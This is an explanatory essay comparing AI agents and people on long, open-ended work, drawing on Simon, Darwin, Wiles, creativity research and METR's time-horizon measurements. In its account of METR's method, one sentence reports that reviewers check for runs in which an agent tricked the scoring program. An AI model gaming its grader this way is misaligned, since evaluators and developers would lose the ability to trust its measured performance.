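# Long-Horizon, Open-Ended Work: AI Systems Compared with People

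## Ill-defined problems, long tasks and AI agents

Long-horizon, open-ended work takes months or years and starts without a clear goal, a known method or an agreed test of success. Examples include building a business and choosing what to research for the next decade. AI systems have improved fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check, mostly in programming and mathematics. Researchers disagree about whether these systems will also come to do open-ended work as well as people do. Their arguments draw on old ideas about what makes a problem clear and on newer facts about how AI systems run and how developers train them.

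Tasks differ in how well defined they are. A mathematician trying to prove a stated theorem has a clear goal, since other mathematicians or a computer program can check a proof line by line, but doesn't know how to reach it. A shopkeeper who wants to run a shop well knows the everyday tasks (order stock, set prices, hire someone), but "well" could mean this year's profit, staff who stay, or a business that still exists in ten years. The results also come in slowly and are hard to separate from the effects of the weather and a nearby competitor. When a biologist chooses a research program, the line of questions that a laboratory will pursue for years, nearly everything is unclear, including what would count as a good choice.

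### Well-defined and ill-defined problems

The AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, gathered the conditions that a perfectly well-defined problem would have to meet:

1. A definite criterion exists for testing any proposed solution, and a machine could apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between in a "problem space", a kind of map of possible positions.
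3. The map includes the permitted moves, and also moves that the solver might merely consider.
4. The map has room for anything the solver can learn about the problem.
5. If the work acts on the outside world, the map predicts the effect of each action with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

An ill-defined problem (Simon wrote "ill structured") leaves at least one of its goal, its permitted moves or its test of success open at the start, and the solver has to work it out along the way. The difference between well-defined and ill-defined problems is one of degree, and it depends partly on how powerful the solver is.

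Even theorem proving is not fully well defined. A mechanical checker can test a proof, and no step can have surprising effects because a proof doesn't act on the outside world. But a mathematician who is stuck may work backwards from formulas that nobody has proved yet, use the proof of another theorem as a guide, or step outside the formal language and reason about it, and no one can list such resources in advance. Simon remarked that ingenuity generally requires going beyond what the solver had laid out at the beginning. He thought it hardly an exaggeration to say that the world contains no well-defined problems, only ill-defined ones that somebody has formalized for a solver. If so, the theorem looks clear because earlier mathematicians worked out how to state it.

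Simon's main example of how people cope is an architect designing a house. The client supplies a family size and a budget. No test identifies the right house, and nobody could list every shape and material the architect might consider (Simon's own attempt includes ice and camel hides). But the architect never faces all of that at once, because the task brings its parts to mind as the work proceeds. A house needs a floor plan and a structure, the structure needs utilities, and the utilities include heating. The heating has to meet a specific requirement, such as 70 degrees indoors when it is 5 below zero outside, so designing it is close to an engineering exercise. Then a drawing or a memory changes the architect's idea of the house, and the next small exercise begins. Simon called such a problem "well structured in the small, but ill structured in the large".

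This way of working has a drawback that grows with the length of the job, because the parts interact. A decision about heating can spoil a floor plan that the architect settled a month earlier for reasons now forgotten. Simon thought much of an architect's skill lay in dividing the job where the parts interact least. He quotes a 1920s account of battleship design in which some fourteen departments had a say in the final arrangements. The hardest stage came when their requirements turned out to overlap and a conference had to trade them off.

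The shopkeeper does the same thing on a smaller scale, turning "run the shop well" into the question of how many umbrellas to order for October. The biologist turns a vague interest in aging into an experiment for this spring. Each small question has an answer, but deciding whether it is the right question to ask takes judgment. Judgment here means choosing well among aims, approaches or results when no quick test can show which is better.

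Simon concluded that AI would need no new kind of mechanism to handle ill-defined problems. He thought it should be enough to join a program that solves well-defined problems to a very large memory that brings up relevant considerations as the work goes on, and that the programs of his day mainly lacked the memory. Language models, trained on an enormous amount of text, now have something like it. But Simon only sketched how known parts might fit together, and he had no program that designed houses. His argument also doesn't cover how well a machine would pick its small questions, which is a large part of what separates a good architect from a poor one.

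### Wicked problems

Rittel and Webber's *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) gave a less hopeful account in the same year. They wrote about public policy problems, such as where to put a freeway or what to do about crime. They called such problems "wicked", in the sense of tricky or vicious, and contrasted them with "tame" ones such as solving an equation or finding checkmate in five moves. They listed ten properties of wicked problems, a few of which matter a great deal for long work of any kind.

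A wicked problem has no agreed formulation. Poverty, for example, might be a matter of low income, which might in turn be caused by the regional economy, people's skills or their health. Each diagnosis points to a remedy, so people cannot settle what the problem is before they start looking for a solution. Wicked problems also lack a stopping rule like checkmate in chess, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. There is no final test of a solution either, because the consequences of a policy spread for years and the later ones may outweigh the early gains. Trial and error helps little, since a city cannot build a freeway to see how it works and then easily remove it.

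Running a shop has these properties in a mild form. The work is never finished, and although a price cut may fill the shop in March, customers may have learned by autumn to wait for sales. A research program has them more strongly. A biologist whose program leads nowhere cannot recover the years spent on it, but can expect some forgiveness. Rittel and Webber, following the philosopher Karl Popper, noted that scientists do not blame a colleague for proposing a hypothesis that later fails, while planners are held responsible for the harm they cause.

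Simon, Rittel and Webber all held that much of the effort goes into shaping a problem before any calculation can start. Simon thought people shape a problem the same way they solve it, by remembering and searching. For Rittel and Webber, shaping a problem was an argument among people who want different things, and no amount of knowledge settles whose aims should count. Simon's account fits a shop with a single owner better than it fits a freeway. A research program lies somewhere between the two, because one scientist can choose it but a whole field decides, over many years, whether it was worth doing.

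### Three durations

People who call a task "long" may mean any of three durations, and much confusion about AI comes from mixing them up.

One measure of a task's length is the time a skilled person needs to finish it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses this time to measure difficulty. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that an AI agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR times people who are new to each task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need less time.

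An agent's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long the agent runs. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write a piece of code in one go and have less to look up. A long run is also weak evidence that a task is hard. In late 2025 the AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire workplace chat app, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts. That running time doesn't show how long a programmer would have needed to build the same app, or how well the app would have held up after a year of use.

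The feedback delay is the time between an action and the first reliable sign of whether it was a good one. The three example tasks differ most in this delay. A theorem may take a person years to prove, but a proof checker can check a finished formal proof soon after it arrives. A shopkeeper can change a price in ten minutes but then has to wait weeks to see the effect. The biologist might settle on a research program in one afternoon and find out ten years later whether it was a good choice. Faster computers shorten only the running time, so an agent that works a thousand times faster than the shopkeeper still has to wait until Christmas to see the season's sales. Models and simulations can shorten the wait, which is one reason architects build them, but only so far as the model resembles the real thing. As Simon pointed out, Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, though he surely did not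 design them to.

### What counts as one long task

Solving a thousand separate mathematics problems that take an hour each would take one person a thousand hours, or about half a year of full-time work. METR counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one problem in an hour without needing to know what the others had found. Searching a text of ten million words for a few hidden facts is the same sort of job, since the searchers can divide up the pages.

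METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. The task is long because later steps depend on earlier ones. Simon's architect faces the same kind of dependence between the heating and the floor plan, but over a shorter time.

By this standard, running a shop for a year is one long task rather than 365 short ones, because what the shopkeeper orders today affects next month's stock, and a customer treated rudely today may not return. A research program is also one long task, since each result changes which question to ask next. The theorem is harder to classify. Once someone has seen that it follows from twenty smaller statements, twenty people can prove those in parallel and the task becomes shorter, but nobody could divide the work of finding the statements. So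 the length of a task, in this sense, depends on what people already know about it, much as Simon said of how well-defined it is.

### How an AI agent works

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a "token") at a time. What it has learned sits in billions of internal numbers, its weights, which its developers set during training. By itself a model can only produce text. An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it acts, receives the result and acts again:

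1. The scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, gives the model its task and a list of tools, such as a command line or a web browser.
2. The model produces text that includes a request to use a tool, for example to run the tests on a piece of code.
3. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the text.
4. The model takes in the longer text and produces its next request. The loop goes on until the model marks the task as finished or the run reaches a limit on time or tokens.

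A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. Instructions, tool results and the record of earlier steps all have to fit inside it, and a run of several weeks produces far more than fits. The scaffold therefore has to drop some of the text, condense it, or store it as notes that the model can look up later. The model's weights usually don't change during the run, so an agent on its fortieth day of running a shop is the same model as on its first day, with more notes. Continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience gained during use, would require more than fixed weights and stored notes.

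An AI agent's setup looks rather like a diagram Simon drew in 1973, with a small workspace that keeps changing, a large memory that feeds it, and an outside world that supplies new information. The likeness supports his guess about the kind of machinery involved, but it doesn't show whether the agent's choices are good.

Scaffolds also affect scores, so each score applies to a model and scaffold together. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a test of everyday office and household tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in one scaffold and worse in another. One of Meta's models scored 56% in the first scaffold and 38.1% in the second. The choice of model generally made more difference than the choice of scaffold.

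In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights towards the behavior that scored well. This suits checkable tasks, whose results a person or a program can quickly and easily judge right or wrong. A proof checker, for example, can grade one attempted proof after another. One real attempt at running the shop takes at least a season, and the grade depends on what the owner meant by "well". A developer could simulate the shop, but then the model would learn whatever the simulation rewards. There are few past research programs to learn from, and each took years to produce results that could be graded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, attributes gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement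 learning and gives choosing a research direction as an example of where it is harder to apply.

### A lasting difference or a passing one?

Tasks with clear goals and easily verified answers are easier both to train AI on and to test, so the evidence is skewed toward them. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) observed that most AI benchmarks consist of such tasks, while in real workplaces goals shift along the way and people may disagree afterwards about whether the job went well. He expects this mismatch to matter more as tasks stretch to weeks and months. Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, which sharply criticizes METR's time-horizon measure, quotes METR's admission that automatic scoring tends to make its tasks less open-ended and reduce the need for value judgments. Researchers therefore know most about AI performance on problems like the theorem and least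 about problems like the research program. They are not much better placed to assess people on such open-ended work, since employers also struggle to judge their workers on it, as Lee noted.

Simon's 1973 view was, in effect, that the difference between people and machines on long, open-ended work is temporary, at least as far as the kind of mechanism goes. Much now depends on how far progress on tasks with an automatic check carries over to work without one, which MIT Technology Review treats as the central question, according to Newsroom America. If most of it carries over, systems that get better at proving theorems will in time also get better at running shops, and perhaps at judging what is worth studying. If little does, machines could improve at proofs for years while human shopkeepers and biologists keep their advantage.

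## What years of work on one problem require of people

People do sometimes finish work of this kind, and there are two sorts of evidence about how they do it. Detailed histories follow one person over many years, but nearly always a person who succeeded. Psychologists and economists have made more careful comparisons, but only of parts of the process, such as how an artist sets up a drawing or how a laboratory handles a strange result, and mostly over hours or months. The histories of Charles Darwin and the mathematician Andrew Wiles are a good place to start because both men's wrong turns are unusually well documented.

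### Darwin's route to natural selection

In July 1837, nine months after returning on the *Beagle*, Darwin opened a notebook on how species change. UC Irvine Libraries' *From So Simple a Beginning* reproduces the notebook's early sketch of a branching tree of species. Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in November 1859. The psychologist Howard Gruber studied the notebooks to trace how Darwin's thinking changed. *Darwin on man* (Gruber and Barrett, 1974) includes both his reconstruction and the text of two previously unpublished notebooks.

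In his first theory, Darwin wrongly supposed that simple living particles, or monads, kept arising from nonliving matter, that each gave rise to a line of species, and that the whole line had a fixed lifespan. He gave this up within months but kept the idea that species are related like the branches of a tree. For the next year he collected facts about variation, inheritance and the methods of animal breeders. On September 28, 1838, while reading Thomas Malthus's argument that human populations tend to outgrow their food, he noted that the same pressure would favor the better-adapted forms of any species.

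In his autobiography, Darwin remembered reading Malthus as the moment when he finally had a theory to work with. Gruber thought the theory took shape more slowly. Darwin had already come across most of its parts, including overproduction, the struggle for existence and selection by breeders, without putting them together. He didn't treat the day as a turning point in his notebook either. His next entry is about sexual curiosity in primates, and he took about two more months to set the theory out as a few plain principles.

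Darwin also worked on many other projects. In 1837 he presented a theory of coral reefs and a paper on how earthworms make soil, and in 1838 he began separate notebooks on the mind and the emotions. From 1846 to 1854 he worked on barnacles. In 1881, forty-four years after the earthworm paper, he published a book on the subject. Gruber later called such a set of linked projects a "network of enterprise". When one project stalled, Darwin could work on another, and he could use what he learned from one in the others. From the barnacles, for example, he learned how much the members of a single species vary.

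Historians disagree about why Darwin waited so long to publish. Gruber emphasized his fear of how people would react to a materialist account of the mind. John van Wyhe (2007), in *Mind the Gap*, argued that Darwin was mostly busy finishing work he had already promised. On either view, the twenty years between theory and book are a poor measure of how hard the problem was. The fifteen months from his first notebook to his reading of Malthus are a better measure, although he already had five years of observations from the voyage. He also had family money, specialists who identified his specimens (the ornithologist John Gould classified the Galápagos birds), and breeders who answered his letters.

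### Wiles and Fermat's Last Theorem

Wiles had a much clearer goal than Darwin. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Wiles found the problem in a public library at age ten. As a young researcher he put it aside, because the known techniques were 130 years old and, as he explains in NOVA's *Solving Fermat*, a person could spend years on it and get nowhere. He worked instead on elliptic curves, a family of cubic equations that his Cambridge supervisor, John Coates, was studying.

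Other mathematicians then gave Wiles a new way to approach the problem. The Taniyama–Shimura conjecture links every elliptic curve to a highly symmetric function called a modular form. In 1985 Gerhard Frey suggested that a solution to Fermat's equation would produce an elliptic curve that could not exist if the conjecture was true. Ken Ribet proved Frey right in 1986, so a proof of the conjecture would also prove Fermat's theorem. Wiles dropped his other research to work on it. The conjecture suited his training and was less risky to work on, because it belonged to mainstream mathematics and even partial results would be worth having.

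He worked on it in near-total secrecy. He told Plus' *Very old problem turns 30* that mentioning the problem brought too much unwanted attention. Even so, his route depended on other people at almost every turn, as the account in NOVA's *The Proof* (1997) makes clear:

| Time | What Wiles did | What other people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 to about 1989 | Looked for a strategy, then replaced elliptic curves with related objects (Galois representations) that he could count | Ribet's link between the conjecture and Fermat |
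| To summer 1991 | Tried to complete the count with Iwasawa theory and got stuck | Coates had taught him Iwasawa theory |
| 1991 to 1993 | Dropped that approach and extended a newer method | Coates told him about the method, by Matthias Flach, who had built on ideas of Kolyvagin |
| May 1993 | Found a trick that covered the last few families of curves | A sentence in a paper by Barry Mazur |
| July to September 1993 | Answered questions about the manuscript and found that one had no answer | Nick Katz read it line by line for two months |
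| Early 1994 | Tried every repair he could think of | Richard Taylor worked on it with him for three months |
| September 19, 1994 | Saw how to combine the failed method with the one he had dropped in 1991 | |

The error shows how long feedback can take even when the goal is a proof. In early 1993, Wiles gave a lecture course at Princeton so that Katz could check the argument without anyone guessing its purpose. The graduate students stopped coming, but Katz stayed, and neither he nor Wiles noticed anything wrong. Wiles announced the result in Cambridge on June 23. According to Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke*, his explanations first failed to satisfy the two reviewers only in late August. The error was in the method he had been extending since 1991, and it was so subtle that he estimated a mathematician would need two or three months of study just to understand it.

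For the next year nobody could tell whether the proof could be repaired. The mathematician Peter Sarnak compared the attempts to fitting a carpet that might be too big for the room, because each fix caused a problem somewhere else. A New York Times headline from June 1994, listed in UC Irvine's *The Saga of Andrew Wiles 1988-1995*, reported that the snag persisted. By then Wiles had concluded that none of the natural repairs would work. He returned to the method in September mainly to understand why it failed, so that he could leave it in peace. He then saw that the obstacle was exactly what his abandoned Iwasawa approach had needed. To see this, he had to remember in detail an attempt that had failed three years earlier.

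### Finding and reframing the problem

Both men made progress partly by changing the question. Psychologists call this "problem finding", and their best-known evidence comes from an art school. In a 1971 study reprinted in *The Systems Model of Creativity* (Csikszentmihalyi, 2014), Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Jacob Getzels brought 31 advanced students, all men, one at a time into a studio with 27 objects on a table. Each student picked some objects, arranged them on a second table and drew until he thought the drawing was done. An observer recorded how many objects he handled before drawing, how unusual his choices were, and whether he just carried them to the second table or felt them, looked through them and tried their moving parts. Five artists and critics then rated the drawings without knowing who had made them.

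Students who explored more before starting to draw made drawings that the judges found more original. The correlation was 0.54, so exploration accounts for about 29% of the variation in the originality ratings. The correlation between exploration and craftsmanship was only 0.28, too weak to be reliable in so small a group. The judges agreed poorly with one another, so the average of their ratings is a rough measure. In the 1971 figures, the correlation between a late final structure and originality was just 0.08, although Csikszentmihalyi recalls in his later introduction to the volume that the best-rated drawings were those whose final form emerged late.

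The study is relevant to years of work because the researchers followed up with the students. *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* (Sawyer) recounts that they traced 27 of the 31 men five years after graduation. Those who had explored most as students were doing better as artists, and of the 11 who had explored least, eight had left art altogether. The result is striking, but the sample was very small, and later research has mostly found a weaker link. *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis* (Abdulla, 2016) pooled 40 studies and found an average correlation of 0.22 between problem finding and creativity, or about 5% of the variation. The published version, *Problem Finding and Creativity* (Abdulla, Paek and colleagues, 2018), reports 6,649 participants. One study from 1976 used a method similar to the art-school experiment and found a negative relationship. Most of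 these studies used short tests, and an hour-long test may miss much of what mattered for Darwin.

Csikszentmihalyi drew on this work to dispute Herbert Simon's claim that creativity is only fast problem solving. Simon had argued that a computer program, given the right information, could repeat in minutes discoveries that took scientists years. Csikszentmihalyi replied that the program was given a problem somebody had already found, while the original scientists had to work out which facts mattered before they could calculate anything. His objection applies to Simon's demonstration but leaves open whether another program could choose the facts for itself.

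Eighteen years after graduation, some of the most promising students from the wider art-school project were selling real estate or renovating houses, and one ran a plumbing business in New Jersey. The women had outscored the men on the creativity tests and impressed their teachers more. Yet none was known professionally, while at least six of the men were becoming established. Csikszentmihalyi concluded that individual talent explains only part of a creative career, because critics, galleries and other gatekeepers decide which work to take up.

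### Using unexpected results

In experimental science, some of the reframing comes from unexpected results. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four molecular biology laboratories at a major American university. He interviewed scientists before and after their weekly lab meetings and recorded the meetings, because he found that much of the new thinking happened there. Dunbar's *How scientists think* covers four meetings of one immunology laboratory, at which scientists presented six experiments with 70 conditions. They had made no prediction for 30 of the conditions. Of the other 40, 22 came out as expected and 18 did not. Times Higher Education gives a higher rate for six years of Dunbar's recordings, with surprises in more than half of the experiments discussed.

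Dunbar counted 176 exchanges in the laboratory about unexpected results and 23 about expected ones. Ten of the 18 unexpected results contradicted the scientist's hypothesis, and eight of those ten led to a new hypothesis. In a case that Dunbar disguised to protect the laboratory, a researcher expected one type of immune cell to enter the heart and another to enter the joints, but found both types in both places. The director asked what the two types had in common. Over the rest of the meeting, the group worked out that entering an organ and starting the disease there were separate mechanisms, though everyone had assumed there was only one.

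Dunbar found that scientists ignored an odd result if it came early in a project and contradicted only a minor working assumption. Foresight Institute's *Learning from science* quotes him as saying that it was not uncommon for someone to spend a month on a project and then discard the data because they made no sense. That may often be sensible, since many strange results are mistakes. It takes skill to tell whether the experiment or the theory is wrong, and there is no quick test for that.

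Colleagues do much of the sorting. At one meeting of an HIV laboratory, a researcher drew 11 general conclusions from his data, and the others narrowed, widened, replaced or threw out seven of them. The colleagues' backgrounds also matter. xcorr's *How real science labs work* (2014) quotes Dunbar's observation that a group whose members had similar backgrounds tended to respond to trouble by altering the experiment, while in more mixed groups a question could move the discussion to a different level.

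People also forget how they got their ideas. Dunbar asked the researcher with the immune cells how the discovery had happened, first after a week and again after one, three and nine months. The researcher never mentioned the comparisons that had led to it or that other people had done part of the reasoning. Memoirs and interviews therefore probably give too much credit to sudden insight and to the person telling the story. This is one reason to trust Darwin's notebooks over his autobiography, and some reason to be cautious about Wiles's recollections.

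### Stored knowledge and time away

Long projects depend on knowledge that people built up before they knew what it was for. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a chess master, a good club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each. The master put back about 16 pieces correctly, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner. Chase and Simon concluded that the master recognized familiar groups of pieces, and Simon estimated that a master knows tens of thousands of them. Gobet and Simon qualified the original result in 1996, when they found with more data that strong players keep a small advantage even on random boards.

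Researchers disagree more about how people acquire such knowledge. In a 1993 study, Anders Ericsson and two colleagues asked violin students in Berlin to estimate how much they had practiced alone by the age of 18. The estimates averaged about 7,400 hours for the best group, 5,300 for a good group and 3,400 for future music teachers. Simonton's *Creative development as acquired expertise* discusses Ericsson's view that deliberate practice may be the main foundation of exceptional performance, and notes a parallel in war, where a commander's experience of battle relative to the opponent's is one of the best predictors of tactical success. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 88 studies, Brooke Macnamara and two co-authors found a much weaker link between practice and performance. Practice accounted for roughly a quarter of the differences in performance in games, about a fifth in music and sports, and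 only around 1% in professional work.

Delayed feedback may explain much of the drop, since a violinist hears each mistake at once, while people in many professions don't learn of theirs right away. Crude measures of skill at work may also partly explain the low figure. Either way, the evidence that practice produces mastery is strongest where feedback is quick.

People also step away from a problem. When Wiles was stuck, he walked by a lake, carrying a pencil and paper in case something came to him. In a 2009 meta-analysis, Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod combined 117 studies on whether breaks help and found a small benefit of about 0.3 standard deviations. Breaks helped more when people had worked on the problem for longer beforehand and when they did something undemanding during the break. The benefit was largest on tasks that required many different ideas. Psychologists still disagree about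 why breaks help. A wrong approach may fade from memory, or the person may come across a useful cue, as Wiles did in Mazur's paper. Most of the breaks in these experiments lasted minutes, so the results are weak evidence about setting an approach aside for three years.

### Deciding when to stop, and who pays

In the winter of 1993 Wiles had to decide whether to keep trying to repair his proof, and people are not good at such decisions. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Barry Staw (1976) had 240 business students play a financial officer choosing which of two company divisions would get research money. Some made the first choice themselves, and others were told that a predecessor had made it. All of them then learned how that division had done and split another $20 million between the two. Students whose own choice had gone badly gave that division about $13 million, compared with roughly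 $9 million in the other conditions. Staw called this escalation of commitment.

The experiment shows that the students' own responsibility affected a decision that should have depended on the division's prospects. It doesn't show that $13 million was the wrong amount, since a struggling division may well need the money. Wiles's persistence looks admirable now because the repair worked. He has said that he might have been on the right track but needed methods that were still a hundred years away. Until the morning of September 19, he couldn't tell his situation from that of someone who would never finish.

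Somebody also has to pay for years without results. Darwin was rich, and Wiles had a professorship that let him keep his main work private for seven years. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compares two ways of funding biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds people for five years at a time, is lenient at the first review and phases out the money if it doesn't renew. The standard grants of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund a specific project for a shorter time, and renewal depends more on early results. The paper compares 73 HHMI investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, weighting the second group so that its earlier record matched that of the investigators.

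HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison predicted and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before, and they moved into new topics more often. This is the pattern to expect if tolerance of failure encourages risk. But HHMI selects its scientists very carefully and gives them more money as well as more time, so these figures can't separate the effect of patience from the effects of selection and funding.

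### How often people fail

Doctoral completion rates are the nearest thing to a count of how many people finish long projects, because a doctorate requires spending years on one piece of original work. The Council of Graduate Schools' Ph.D. Completion Project (2008) found that 57% of doctoral students in its sample, mostly at American universities, had finished within ten years. The figure was 64% in engineering, 55% in mathematics and the physical sciences, and 49% in the humanities. Some of those who left had found better jobs or run out of money, so leaving isn't always a failure at the work. But these students had the advantages of being selected and having a supervisor, who often supplied the problem.

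Even famous laboratories have mixed results. Dunbar reported the outcomes of ten projects in three of the laboratories he studied. Six led to discoveries or major advances, one yielded two publications without reaching its goal, two made little progress, and one failed. Dunbar attributed the laboratories' success to their willingness to take risks, combining safe experiments with bold ones. However, he had chosen them for their reputation and had no unsuccessful laboratories to compare them with, so his study would have missed scientists who took the same risks and got nothing.

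The same bias affects any lesson from Darwin or Wiles. Suppose that a thousand mathematicians each give seven years to a famous problem and one of them solves it. All thousand were persistent, so someone who studies only the winner learns, at best, that persistence is necessary. Mathematicians failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for about 350 years, and before 1993 both Coates and Ribet thought the conjecture behind it was out of reach. The art-school study, though small, is more useful here because the researchers measured the students before anyone knew who would succeed.

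A fair comparison therefore sets machines against the usual run of human attempts as well as the famous ones. The individual mostly has to:

1. Choose a problem worth years of work, and restate it until some part of it gives way.
2. Keep several lines of work going, and remember failed attempts well enough to use them later.
3. Notice results that don't fit, and judge whether the experiment or the idea is at fault.
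4. Build up a large stock of knowledge in the field and keep adding to it during the project.
5. Decide when to press on, take a break or give up, without a test that settles the matter.

Colleagues and institutions mostly have to:

6. Supply criticism, missing pieces and careful checking from people who know different things.
7. Provide money and patience through long stretches with nothing to show.

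## The case that the gap is closing

People who expect machines to catch up on long work point to how fast the length of the tasks AI systems can do has grown. They don't usually claim that an AI system can already do what Darwin or Wiles did. In 2019 the best language model could do programming tasks that take a person about two seconds. By late 2026 the best public models had roughly an even chance of completing tasks that take a person a working week. If models fail at longer tasks mainly because they make mistakes and don't recover, every gain in reliability lets them do longer tasks, and there is no particular reason for progress to stop at a month or a year. A company can also split a long project into pieces and run many copies of a model at once. And AI systems have begun to speed up the research that produces their successors. On this view, machines will gradually acquire the skills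 that years of work demand of people, such as remembering failed attempts or judging when to give up, as they did the skills needed for a day's work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of the evidence comes from METR's time horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a programmer a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster without breaking anything. A computer scores every task. The measurement then goes as follows:

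1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks, and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, so one very slow worker distorts it less than an ordinary average.) For 21 of the original tasks METR had no human timing, and its researchers estimated one.
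2. An agent attempts each task several times, about eight in the 2025 paper and six now. Reviewers at METR look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program.
3. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at a human level.
4. METR fits an S-shaped "logistic" curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
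5. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

In its simplest form the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Only the ratio of t to h matters, so going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from 20 hours to 40.

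METR put GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds about half the time, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Its success rate varied widely among tasks near that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Length therefore leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a model, and the curve describes an average over very different tasks.

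### What the measurements show

| Measurement | Tasks | Newest models, 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper | 170 | o3: 110 minutes | About 7 months since 2019 |
| January 2026 | 228 | Claude Opus 4.5: 5 hours 20 minutes | 7 months since 2019, 4.3 since 2023, 2.9 since 2024 |
| Early 2026 | 228 | Claude Opus 4.6: about 12 hours | |
| November 2026 | Longer and more open-ended tasks added | Near a working week | 3.6 months |

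The long-run trend in the 2025 paper is quite firm. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. A 2023 version of GPT-4 got stuck repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its 31 failed runs, while OpenAI's later o1 did so in only 2 of 32. o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, twice as often as GPT-4, though its failures came on harder tasks. So the horizon lengthened partly because agents responded better to setbacks, which long work also requires of people.

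In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The new mix of tasks lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates rest on mostly the same models. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about seven months.

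Claude Opus 4.6 then came close to the limit of what METR's task suite could measure. After correcting a curve-fitting mistake in March, METR put its estimate at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR needs tasks that a model fails to locate the model's limit, and by one count Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

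The November update dealt with this by adding much longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported a doubling every 3.6 months, about tenfold a year, and put the newest models near a working week. Models did much worse, however, on the tasks that call for judgment. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours had reached a similar figure, 30 to 40 hours. He worked from Anthropic's internal index of model capability, as Naam explains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

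A doubling time of 3.6 months falls between the January estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. The comparison is rough because the task sets differ, but progress in public models doesn't seem to have slowed, and on this measure it hasn't clearly sped up again either. The lack of a slowdown is informative because some people had predicted one. *METR Time Horizons*, a post responding to the January figures, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing, because a large budget is much harder to increase tenfold than a small one.

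Separate evidence points to faster progress since "reasoning" models arrived, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress accelerated on three measures. All three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and Epoch AI cautions that other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way.

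### Objections to the measure

Witkin has criticized the method in the most detail, beginning with the human timings. The 2025 paper has about three per task, and METR found the workers mainly through its employees' professional contacts. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so slower workers earned more. If the human times are too long, every horizon is too long as well. METR also paid bonuses for speed, which would tend to shorten the times. But METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its workers were new to each task. When it timed a few repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

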